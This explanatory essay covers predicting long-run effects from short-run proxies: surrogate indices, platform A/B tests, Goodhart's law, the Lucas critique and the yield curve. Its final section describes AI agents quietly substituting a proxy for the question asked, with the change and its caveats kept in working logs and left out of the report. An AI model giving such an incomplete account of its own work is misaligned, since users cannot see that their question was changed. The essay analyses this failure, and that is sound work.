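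*Comparability* fails if the same early results now lead to different earnings than they did in the old records. If a qualification is now worth only $2,000, the programme's true effect is −$200, and the effect estimated from the index has the wrong sign. A recession that lowers everyone's earnings by $3,000, whatever their early results, doesn't bias the estimate, because the index is $3,000 too high in both groups and the error cancels out. The old records also have to include people like those in the experiment, or the index can't be estimated for them.

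Athey and colleagues could check both assumptions in GAIN, the Californian job-assistance experiment, because they had the full nine years of data. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The index's estimate was 1.1 points with one quarter of early data and 6.1 points with six quarters. Averaging the programme's effect on employment over the first six quarters would have given 11.7 points, which is too high because the effect later faded.

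With one quarter of data, surrogacy clearly failed. Long-term employment was 5.2 percentage points higher among people in the programme than among people in the control group with the same early results. With six quarters, this gap was only 0.4 points and no longer statistically significant. Comparability failed even with six quarters of data, as long-term employment was a statistically significant 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among similar people at the other sites. A uniform gap like this cancels out when the programme and control groups are compared, which may be why the estimate was still close.

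The precision of this answer comes mostly from the assumptions. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption and used only the fact that an employment rate must lie between 0 and 100%, six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points. They suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results, so that other researchers don't have to rely on the assumptions alone.

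*Estimating long term treatment effects* tests the index on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, regardless of the estimation method. The researchers suspect that important surrogates were missing and that the prediction models were biased. The standard errors were about half those of the actual long-run results, so some people might accept the bias for the added precision. The researchers suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound. But this makes sense only where the index usually underestimates effects, and there is reason to expect it to overestimate them on online platforms.

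### When short-run and long-run behaviour share a cause

Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give an example from streaming services. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions.

Suppose half of a service's subscribers have plenty of free time. They watch ten hours a week, and 85% of them still subscribe a year later. The others watch five hours, and 70% of them stay. In these records, each extra hour goes with 3 percentage points more retention. But suppose an extra hour causes only 1 of those points, and the rest come from having more free time. If a new algorithm gets everyone to watch one more hour a week, an index based on these records will predict a gain of 3 points, but the real gain will be 1.

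Surrogacy fails here even though the algorithm affects retention only through watching. Among people who watch the same number of hours, those with the new algorithm have less free time on average, because the algorithm added one of those hours. They are more likely to cancel than people who watch that much without it.

A more accurate prediction model wouldn't solve this, since hours watched predict retention partly because they reflect free time. The researchers also found no sign in the nine development trials that the bias depended on how accurately the model predicted outcomes. The bias can also make an index underestimate a programme's effect, as it did in Job Corps.

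A 21-month experiment at Pandora, an online radio service, shows how hard it is to remove such confounding with statistical controls. The experiment varied how many adverts people heard, so it provided a benchmark for methods that use only observational data. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that these methods, some of which used detailed controls or followed the same people over time, often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

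### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many randomised experiments can use them to avoid comparing busy people with people who have free time. Suppose one past change to the streaming service raised watching by two hours a week and retention by 2 percentage points, and another raised watching by half an hour a week and retention by half a percentage point. Each experiment assigned people at random, so the groups being compared had about the same amount of free time. Both experiments give the true value of 1 percentage point per weekly hour of watching.

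Bibaut and colleagues use past experiments as *instruments*. An instrument, such as the rotation of contractors in Detroit, is a source of variation in short-run behaviour that is unrelated to the hidden common cause. The index then uses the causal relation estimated from the experiments instead of the ordinary average from the old records.

This method still assumes that the whole effect passes through the surrogates. It also assumes that the surrogates and the hidden cause contribute separately to the outcome, so that an extra hour of watching changes a busy person's retention as much as anyone else's. Bibaut and colleagues have an extension for effects that partly bypass the main surrogates, but it needs other short-run measurements rich enough to adjust for the missing part.

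Free time can also bias the results from past experiments if their effects are small. Even with random assignment, one group will have slightly more free time by luck, so it will both watch more and stay longer. If luck accounts for half of the variation in measured short-run effects, a line fitted across experiments gives 2 points per hour, halfway between the true 1 and the misleading 3. *Evaluating for the long term* describes a way to show this bias by randomly reshuffling who counts as treated. This removes any real effects, but the short-run and long-run "effects" are still strongly related. Bibaut and colleagues avoid the bias by splitting each experiment's users into two halves, because luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other.

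### The proximal surrogate index

A city with one training programme has no set of past experiments to learn from. Hung and Chen's *proximal surrogate index*, from January 2026, instead uses two extra measurements that each provide some information about the hidden common cause.

In job training, that cause might be ability. The first measurement, W, could be a test score from before the training. It reflects ability, but neither the programme nor early employment can change it. The second, Z, could be a post-training survey of how confident people feel when looking for work. The programme may affect the answers, but among people with the same ability and early employment, the answers must be unrelated to later earnings.

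It isn't enough to add the test score to an ordinary regression. A score measures ability with error, so people with the same score still differ in ability, and some of the confounding remains. The second measurement makes it possible to correct for that error. In the old records, the method looks for a function h that satisfies

E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X].

Among people with the same S and X, survey answers can predict later earnings only because they reflect ability. To match that pattern, h has to give the test score enough weight to make up for its inaccuracy. The city then uses h in place of μ, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

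In the Job Corps test, W was whether someone had a high-school equivalency certificate and Z was whether English was their mother tongue. The proximal index gave a gain of $16.43 a week, close to the trial's $15.30. Adding the two variables to the standard index as ordinary controls barely changed its estimate of about $7. These results are encouraging, but the proximal index had a standard error of $7.92, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about $1 to $32 and includes both the trial's estimate and the standard index's.

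The choice of Z is also debatable, because employers may pay more for fluent English even when ability and work history are the same. Like the standard index, the method can't detect an effect that bypasses the surrogates. Hung and Chen made both datasets by randomly splitting one trial, so comparability was not in question in this test.

### Pooling experiments

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that treats each past experiment, rather than each person, as one observation and learns how short-run effects turn into long-run effects. If effects have typically halved between the third week and the eighth, it predicts that a new effect will halve too. The method doesn't need surrogacy, the assumption that the surrogates carry the whole effect. For each new experiment, it uses only the past experiments whose early effects followed the most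 similar path.

It instead assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population of experiments as the old ones. A company also needs many old experiments, because each one, however large, counts as one observation for each metric.

Hartog and colleagues used 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects on day 55 from effects on days 6 to 19. If the standard assumptions of surrogacy and comparability both held and the relation were linear, early effects should predict later effects in the same way that the control group's early averages predict its later averages. The two relationships differed (p = 0.00002), which gave the researchers reason to doubt those assumptions.

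The new method predicted later experiments more accurately than two index-like methods that work with group averages. Hartog and colleagues couldn't compare it with the surrogate index because they had no data on individual users. Their theory assumes that experiments are large enough for chance not to matter. If that's wrong, the accuracy figures may be too favourable, because the same users appear in the early and late measurements and a chance difference that lasts until day 55 looks like a correct prediction.

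### What online platforms have found

Companies have a lot of experience predicting long-run effects from short-run measurements. *Evaluating for the long term*, from August 2026, reports on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem was to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users in six months from seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. The paper notes that companies may face a similar problem when they adjust a chatbot's model or instructions.

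Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. They also agreed that the public literature probably overstates the problem because reversals make interesting stories. They found that the simplest surrogate, the early value of the long-run metric itself, was often hard to improve on.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares launch decisions for 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. One set of decisions used the first 14 days of data to predict average results over 63 days, and the other used the measured 63-day results. A variant would be launched if its effect was positive and statistically significant. The two sets of decisions agreed about 95% of the time.

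The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most variants made no clear difference. The index identified 65% of the variants that deserved a launch based on the 63-day results, and 79% of the variants it identified deserved one. Together, these three figures imply that only about one variant in ten deserved a launch, so a rule of never launching anything would have matched the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes agreement more likely.

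The index never chose a variant that was significantly harmful, but it chose fewer than 100 variants, so the true rate of harmful choices could plausibly be 3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could still benefit overall from shorter tests. It would need to run about 53% more tests to make up for the missed launches, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that the additional ideas tested would be equally good.

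In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), effect estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable, after the first month, from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing a policy to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the status quo.

### Where signs reverse

The workshop participants said reversals are more common in some pricing experiments, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and changes to how a platform judges the quality or relevance of content.

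For a random group of users, Facebook removed several parts of its ranking formula that favour high-quality content, including the ones that push down clickbait. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active overall than other users.

YouTube tried the opposite change and ranked tabloid-style videos lower. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Similarly, when Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

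In all three cases, the short-run metric favoured low-quality content or unnecessary notifications. People may click on these for a while before they lose interest in the platform. A two-week test of any of these changes could easily have led to the wrong decision, and the Netflix comparison couldn't have detected a reversal that takes two years.

Short-run and long-run effects differ in size more often than in sign. At Pinterest, a feature that put badges on the app raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. In Pandora's experiment, effects could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months.

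### How much this record can show

The platforms' experience is good evidence about small changes to a ranking algorithm over a few months. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. Most have effects close to zero. At Netflix, about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant. A reversal is hard to detect when neither the short-run nor the long-run effect is clearly different from zero, so many of these experiments provide little evidence about how often signs change. Participants warned that simple surrogates may predict poorly for new products or radical changes.

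The few long experiments are also not a random sample. Teams usually stop an ordinary test early if it has a very large effect, good or bad, and save long tests for the most important changes. Because they tend to drop changes that look harmful, reversals from bad to good could be more common than the record suggests. If YouTube had ended its test after three weeks, nobody would have learned that watch time later recovered. *Evaluating for the long term* acknowledges that systematic public evidence is scarce and that much of its argument relies on participants' reports from their own companies.

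The platforms' low rate of reversals offers little reassurance to a city with a new training programme. The programme is a large change in people's lives, it temporarily lowers employment by design, and the city cares about its effects over the next five years.

### Good decisions from biased estimates

Two companies at the workshop reported that their surrogate indices, estimated from observational data, were highly consistent with long-run results. The companies had checked whether the indices led to the same launch decisions, but not whether they predicted the size of the effects. An index can lead to the same decisions even when it predicts the size of the effects poorly.

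In the streaming example, the index overstates every effect threefold. The company still makes the right decisions if it launches every change with a positive predicted effect, and it still ranks competing changes correctly. But an expensive new algorithm might be worth launching only if it raises retention by at least 2 points. If the index predicts a gain of 3 points, the real gain is only 1, and the company loses money by launching it.

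The estimate may also look far more certain than it is. With one quarter of data from GAIN, the index gave an estimated effect of 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.7. The real effect was 6.4 points, far outside that interval. A decision based on the sign would still have been correct, because the programme raised employment.

Such intervals are narrow because the index replaces each person's actual outcome with a prediction. If early results explain little of the variation in people's outcomes, the predictions hardly vary, and neither does the estimate. The interval accounts for random error but not for errors in the assumptions. Workshop participants thought this precision speeds up decisions but can destroy trust if a precise estimate later proves wrong.

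A company can check whether an index gets the size of effects right only by running some experiments long enough to measure the outcome itself. Participants broadly agreed that even a few such experiments are usually worth running. But they thought an index works well only for the type of experiment it comes from, so a long test of notifications may be little help in checking an index for ranking changes.

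## When a proxy that used to work stops working

In advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time until the disease got worse predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly in ten trials, but much less well in a later set of 22. Every method described so far uses past cases to estimate how a proxy relates to a target, so any of them can become outdated when that relation changes. A *regime* is a period or setting in which the relation stays the same. When the regime changes, an analyst may be able to correct the old estimate or may have to measure the target again, depending on what changed.

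### Four kinds of change

Suppose a clinic uses a reported fever as a proxy for flu. Last winter, 100 out of every 1,000 patients had flu, and 80 of those reported a fever. Of the 900 without flu, 90 reported one. So 80 of the 170 patients who reported a fever, or 47%, had flu. A doctor who still uses that 47% this winter could be wrong for any of four reasons.

| What changes | Fever and flu | Fever but no flu | Chance of flu, given a fever |
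|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Flu becomes more common (30% of patients) | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| The mix of patients changes (more older people) | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| A new strain causes fever in only 30% of cases | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Patients learn that a fever gets them seen sooner | 80 | 270 | 23% |

In the third row, 90% of younger patients with flu report a fever, but only 40% of those over 65 do. The share of patients over 65 rose from 20% last winter to 80% this winter. In the last row, 30% of patients without flu now report a fever, up from 10%.

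If the only change is that flu has become more common, the doctor can reweight last winter's records. Flu is now three times as common, so she gives each patient with flu a weight of 3 and each patient without it a weight of 7/9. The reweighted records give the correct 77% chance that a patient with a fever has flu. She can find the new flu rate without testing anyone. If 31% of patients now report a fever, the flu rate p satisfies 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.31, so p is 30%.

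Reweighting also works when the mix of patients changes. Last winter, 50% of younger patients with a fever had flu, compared with 31% of older ones. Weighting those two figures by the ages of the patients who now report a fever gives 36%. This works only if the old records include enough older patients and age is the only difference that matters. Of the four changes, only a change in the mix of patients is compatible with the comparability assumption behind the surrogate index, provided that the analyst adjusts for age.

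Reweighting the old records can't fix the problems in the last two rows, because those records contain nobody with the new strain and nobody who had a reason to exaggerate. The clinic has to test some patients for flu again. If patients are responding to the clinic's own rule, the new data may soon go out of date too, because patients can also respond to the next rule.

A change in how well fever indicates flu is easy to mistake for a change in how common flu is. When patients exaggerate, 35% of them report a fever. A doctor who thinks flu has become more common would calculate a flu rate of 36%, although it's still 10%. With the new strain, only 12% report a fever, and the same calculation gives 3%.

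### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu activity from people's searches, and its estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects doctors' reports of how many visits involve flu-like illness, but it took one to two weeks to publish them. Google could produce an estimate within about a day.

Google's researchers described the method in the journal *Nature* in 2009. They compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's figures from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 terms that together fitted those figures best. A single equation converted the share of searches using those terms into an estimated share of doctor visits. On later data that the researchers hadn't used for fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

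In spring 2009, swine flu began to spread outside the normal flu season, and Google's search-based flu estimates were far too low. Google revised the model that autumn. David Lazer and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2014 that the original version had partly been tracking winter rather than flu. With so many search terms and only 1,152 data points, some terms were bound to match the flu season by coincidence. Google had already removed some of these, such as searches about high-school basketball.

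From August 2011, Google Flu Trends' estimates exceeded the CDC's figures in 100 out of 108 weeks, and at the peak of the 2012–13 season they were almost double. News coverage of a bad flu season may have led healthy people to search for flu. Google had also changed its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which could send someone with a cough to pages about flu. Either would raise the proxy without more illness, as happens when patients exaggerate, although nobody here was trying to fool the model. These explanations are plausible but hard to check, since Google never published the full list of search terms.

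Data on the target kept arriving throughout, only a little late. Lazer and colleagues found that projecting forward from the CDC's two-week-old figures gave an average error about a third lower than Flu Trends did. Combining the two sources cut the error by more than half, so searches were still informative when CDC data were used to correct them. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. A city estimating earnings five years ahead can't correct its estimates this way, because its first data on the target arrive in the fifth year.

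### The Lucas critique

In economic policy, people often have good reasons to change their behaviour when the policy changes. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this into a general objection to the statistical models that governments used for comparing policies. In slightly simplified form, such a model is

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y describes the economy, x is the policy, ε is a random shock and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists put a new path for x into the model and left θ as it was. But θ summarises people's decisions, and those depend on what people expect the policy to be. A new policy will therefore tend to change θ as well.

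One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100, interest is 14% a year, and the machine loses 15% of its value each year. If we ignore other taxes, using it for a year costs the firm $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price to $90 and the cost of a year's use to $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

Now suppose the credit comes and goes every other year, and firms know this. In a year with the credit, a firm buys the machine for $90 and ends the year with one worth $85, because the next buyer gets no credit. With interest, the year's use costs $17.60. In a year without the credit, the firm pays $100 and ends up with a machine worth $76.50, so the year's use costs $37.50. Switching the credit on therefore saves $19.90, almost seven times as much as the permanent credit did.

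In Lucas's model, investment responds in proportion to this cost. An economist who studied a credit that firms believed was permanent and used the result to predict the effect of a temporary one could be wrong by a factor of seven. In a more realistic case, where the credit is off for an average of five years and on for one, the factor is about 4.5. The effect of the same dollar of credit depends on what firms expect to happen next year.

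Lucas applied the same reasoning to the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. In his model, when the price of their own product rises, suppliers can't immediately tell whether all prices are rising, so they partly mistake general inflation for higher demand and produce more. Data from a period with steady average inflation would then appear to show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But if a government keeps inflation permanently higher, suppliers come to expect it, and the extra output disappears.

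Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run, because forecasters often re-estimated their equations and adjusted them for recent errors, much as someone could have corrected Flu Trends with CDC data. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. He thought economists could predict those effects if the policy followed a stable rule that everyone understood, because they could then work out what people would expect. He also noted that some drift in θ has causes unrelated to expectations, such as technological change. This kind of drift is more like the new flu strain than the exaggerating patients.

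### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart drew a similar conclusion from the UK's experience with a new approach to managing its money supply, adopted in 1971. In a 1975 paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, he described the results as "troublesome and at times unhappy". His law is that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone relies on it to control the economy. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, whichever monetary measure the authorities targeted soon lost its relation to incomes or inflation, because bankers changed their behaviour to meet the target.

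Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns regularities that are real, not coincidental, but depend heavily on the institutions of the time. For example, the link between money and inflation held when banks had no monetary target to meet.

A more popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure". The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* attributes this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and argues that it can't be right as it stands. Goodhart advised on the 1989 law that introduced inflation targeting in New Zealand, so he did not oppose all targets. A central bank wants low inflation for its own sake, but it cares about the money supply mainly because of its relation to something else, and that relation can collapse.

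People now use "Goodhart's law" for several different problems, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. Choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy tends to pick cases where the score was too high by luck. Pushing a proxy far beyond its usual range can take it to where its old relation to the target no longer holds. Changing a proxy does nothing to the target if the two only share a cause, just as moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather. Finally, people may game the proxy to get what they want. Only gaming requires people to change their behavior in response to the measure.

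### Models built on causes can break too

Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes, the available technology and limits on resources. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that models built on these "deep parameters" are vulnerable too. *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* (1984) had already reported that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed the critique's logic also applies to the method proposed by Lucas and his fellow economist Thomas Sargent.

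One difficulty is that the method compares policy rules as if people expected each rule to last forever. If governments do change their rules, sensible people will anticipate this, so their behaviour under the old rule will already reflect their guesses about the next one. An economist who ignores this will get the "deep" parameters wrong.

Causal knowledge can also go out of date. Suppose a perfect randomised trial showed in 2015 that early jobs raise later earnings because people learn skills in them. If employers have since automated the tasks that taught beginners those skills, the effect may be much smaller today, even though the trial's finding was correct in 2015.

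Causal models are still useful when this happens, because usually only part of a model has changed, and an analyst who knows which part can keep the rest.

### Transportability diagrams

A *transportability diagram* helps an analyst work out what can be kept when the setting changes. *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2018) defines it for two settings that share a causal diagram. The analyst copies the diagram and adds a marker, with an arrow pointing to a variable, wherever the two settings might differ in how that variable responds to its direct causes or in the unmeasured influences on it. The variables without markers matter most, because the analyst is claiming that their mechanisms are the same in both settings.

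Suppose a training programme affects later earnings only by helping people find a job within three months, and early jobs and later earnings have no common cause. In an old city's records, 50% of people with an early job earned more than $30,000 in the fifth year, compared with 20% of people without one. A new city runs a three-month experiment in which the programme raises early employment from 40% to 60%.

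If the cities differ only in how easy it is to find work, the marker points to the early job:

programme → job at three months → earnings in year five

marker → job at three months

The new city can then combine its own employment figures with the old city's earnings records. With an asterisk for the new city, a for the programme, s for the early job and y for earning more than $30,000,

P*(y | do(a)) = Σₛ P(y | s) P*(s | do(a)).

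With the programme, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38% will earn more than $30,000. Without it, 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32% will. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points, and the new city has this estimate without waiting five years.

But suppose most early jobs in the new city are with temp agencies and lead nowhere, so that only 25% of people with an early job will earn more than $30,000, against 20% of those without one. The true effect is then 1 percentage point, but the formula still gives 6. The old city's P(y | s) no longer applies, but the three-month data would look the same if it did, so the new city can only learn its own P(y | s) by following people until the fifth year.

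Tikka and Karvanen use these diagrams for a related problem, in which researchers have experiments on surrogates but none on the outcome. They treat each experiment as if it came from a separate setting and mark the variables that it neither measured nor randomised. An existing algorithm for transport problems can then look for a formula that combines the experiments.

An analyst needs to know both settings to decide where the markers belong in the diagrams, and one who cautiously marks every variable won't be able to apply any findings from one setting to the other. But to draw the diagrams, the analyst has to state what must stay the same, which is useful when a long-trusted signal points to something that doesn't happen.

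### The inverted yield curve

Long-term government bonds usually pay higher interest than short-term ones. When they pay less, the *yield curve* is inverted. This often means that investors expect the central bank to cut interest rates, as central banks tend to do in a recession. Michael Bauer and Thomas Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco reported in 2018 that an inversion had preceded every US recession since 1955 by 6 to 24 months, with only one false alarm, in the mid-1960s.

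In the autumn of 2022 the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell below the three-month yield, where it stayed until December 2024. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has a model that converts the gap between these two yields into a probability of recession twelve months later. In May 2023 the model's estimate for May 2024 was about 70%. No recession began in 2023 or 2024, and the economy grew by nearly 3% in each year.

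By the usual standard, which requires a recession to start within 6 to 24 months, the yield-curve inversion that began in 2022 was a false alarm, even if a recession comes later. It's harder to tell whether the relation has broken down, because even an accurate 70% forecast should be wrong 30% of the time. Before 2022, all eight US recessions since the late 1960s had followed an inversion, with no false alarms in between. A simple rule for estimating a probability from a short record, (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), puts the chance that a recession will follow the next inversion at 90% after eight successes in eight trials, and 82% after eight in nine. The earlier record was also a bit lucky, because it counts the 2019 inversion as having predicted the 2020 recession, and bond investors in 2019 almost certainly weren't predicting a pandemic.

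There are good reasons to think the link between yield-curve inversions and recessions was weaker this time. The Federal Reserve had raised short-term rates steeply to fight inflation, so investors could expect rate cuts simply because they thought inflation would fall. The Fed also held a huge stock of bonds, which may have kept long-term yields low and made inversions more likely. Many households and companies had borrowed at low fixed rates before 2022, so the higher rates took longer to hurt them.

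People may also have acted on the signal. Campbell Harvey, the economist who documented the link between the yield curve and recessions in the 1980s, suggested in early 2023 that companies which knew about it would prepare, for instance by hiring more cautiously, and that this could help prevent a severe recession. If they did, the signal failed partly because people knew about it. With only one such episode, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributed. The yield curve is still worth using, but its past record is no longer a good guide to how often it will be right.

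### A past rate in mathematics

A past rate can also stop working as a proxy for a future one, and much more abruptly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the entire period from 1992 to 2025.

Those 34 years therefore had at most 31 resolutions, or 0.9 a year. A forecaster who relied on this rate would have expected fewer than 0.5 in six months, and the actual number was about 70 times the forecast. If resolutions came independently at the old rate, the chance of five or more in six months would have been about 1 in 9,000. A forecaster who instead used the rate from the best earlier year, which had four resolutions, would have expected two.

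The old rate depended on how many mathematicians worked on these problems and how quickly they made progress. Then AI systems began to solve them, alone or with people. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. Reweighting the record from 1992 to 2025 could not have produced the new rate, because it contains no problems solved this way.

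The new rate is also an unreliable proxy. At 32 every six months, the remaining 68 problems would all be solved in only about 13 months, and they may well be harder than the ones solved first. OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a 9% success rate, while an earlier announcement reported 45%. Any forecast based on these rates needs to account for which problems the models were given.

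Some people have used the old record to forecast progress in other fields. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* suggests that how long mathematical problems take to solve may be informative about open theoretical problems in AI, as far as the two are similar. It warns that its sample consists of conjectures that people remember, and that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. Better sampling of the past could reduce this problem with the mix of cases, but it wouldn't have revealed what happened in 2026.

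### What a language model learned, and when

A language model can rely on an outdated pattern without any sign of it in the answer. It learns from text written before a certain date, its *cutoff*. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 has learned from decades of text in which famous problems almost always stay open, but it has seen nothing about the 32 that were resolved later that year. If someone asks it how many will be solved next year and it can't search the web, it will probably give a number that made sense in 2025.

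A later training cutoff only partly solves this problem. Text about a relation accumulates for as long as the relation holds, so many years of articles describe the inverted yield curve as a nearly perfect signal of a recession, and far fewer discuss its failure. Web search may not be enough either, because a model can retrieve the news that the curve inverted last week and still assume the signal is as reliable as old articles said it was.

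In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (November 2026), Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon studied a related weakness. They asked each of four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, whether it remembered the outcomes of 1,300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had resolved in 2023 and 2024, and what details it could recall. For each question used to test forecasting, they then found the ten most similar past questions and checked whether the model's recall of those went with better forecasts.

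Forecasts were worst where a model had confidently recalled the wrong outcomes. The squared error of a forecast was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten similar questions where the model recalled the wrong outcome instead of the right outcome with some wrong details. It was only about 0.007 higher for each question where the model recalled nothing. For scale, answering 50% to everything gives a squared error of 0.25. Wrong details made no detectable difference if the outcome was right, so a model that misremembers the date of an awards ceremony may still forecast the next one quite well.

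The study is observational, and Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that recall and forecasting could share a cause. If the training data contain little about a topic, a model may misremember the topic's past and misjudge its future, and correcting the false memories might not improve the forecasts. The resolved questions all date from 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent forecasts may be memories. For questions that were still open, the researchers could only compare forecasts with market prices. Better recall went with forecasts closer to those prices, which can themselves be wrong.

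The models in this study did worse where they recalled the past incorrectly. A model that relies on an outdated relation may still recall the past correctly. To measure errors from outdated relations, researchers would need to ask about relations that changed after the model's training cutoff and compare its forecasts with what happened.

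## How AI agents come to answer a different question

In the job-training example, the city asked about earnings in five years, and the agent answered from employment figures at three months. This is *question substitution*, answering a question about a proxy signal as if it were the question about the target outcome. The substitution can happen gradually, because an agent handles a request in several steps and can move a little further from what the user asked at each one.

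| Step | How the question can change | How the disclosure can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | "Will the programme raise earnings?" becomes "Will participants do well?" | The agent doesn't mention that it chose between several readings |
| Choose a measure | Earnings in the fifth year become "success in the labour market" | The report uses the broad phrase, which seems to cover earnings |
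| Look for data | The agent looks for earnings records and finds none | The failed search appears only in the agent's log |
| Settle for what is available | Employment at three months replaces earnings | The agent explains the choice in its working notes but not in its answer |
| Compute | The share of participants with jobs replaces the programme's effect | The calculation is correct, so checking the arithmetic reveals nothing |
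| Report | "70% have jobs" becomes "the programme will probably raise earnings" | The city asked for a yes or no, which leaves no room for a caveat |

Each change looks minor on its own, but by the end the agent has dropped the comparison, the five years and the earnings from the question. The city usually sees only the report, so it can't tell that the question changed.

Errors in the computing step are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) uses the term *method-data mismatch* for applying a statistical method to data that don't meet its requirements. The arithmetic is right, but the result doesn't answer the causal question. In one example, an analysis of insurance claims finds a statistically significant fall in costs, with narrow confidence intervals. But the comparison group has a different insurance product with different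 rules for handling claims. The data also cover only two earlier periods, too few to test whether costs in the two groups had been moving in parallel. This mistake used to be limited to people who had the skill to run the method but not to check its assumptions. Now an AI system will run the method for anyone, on whatever data they provide.

People have a similar habit, which Kahneman and Frederick call *attribute substitution* in *Representativeness Revisited*, a 2002 chapter: someone who faces a difficult question answers an easier one instead, without noticing. A classic example is the question of whether a shy, tidy man is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. People tend to judge which of the two he resembles more, and forget that there are far more farmers than librarians. When an AI agent makes this kind of switch, it is sometimes visible in the code or notes in the agent's log.

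### Substitution by designers

The people who build a prediction system can also replace the intended question with a different one, and that single choice then applies to everyone who uses the system. Many US health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

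The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the extra help, which is a question about the effect of an action. They assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, which changed the question to one about future health. The developers then changed the question again by building the algorithm to predict health-care costs.

Sick people usually cost more to treat, which makes cost a plausible proxy for need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because of unequal access to care. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average, but their care cost only 12% more. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. If equally sick patients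 had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of the patients getting extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A company that checked the predictions only against actual costs could have concluded that the algorithm worked well. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which are much closer to what the health systems cared about.

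These developers chose their measure once, and anyone with access to the design could see it. A general-purpose agent chooses a new measure for each request, so nobody can review the choice in advance.

### Using a weaker proxy than the model's own knowledge

Some language models rely on a poor proxy even when they have better information. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models comparison questions, such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked each model for the underlying numbers, such as each river's length. The models' numbers were consistently a better guide to the right answer than their direct comparisons. For example, a model might give a greater length for the Danube than for the Rhine but pick the Rhine when asked which is longer.

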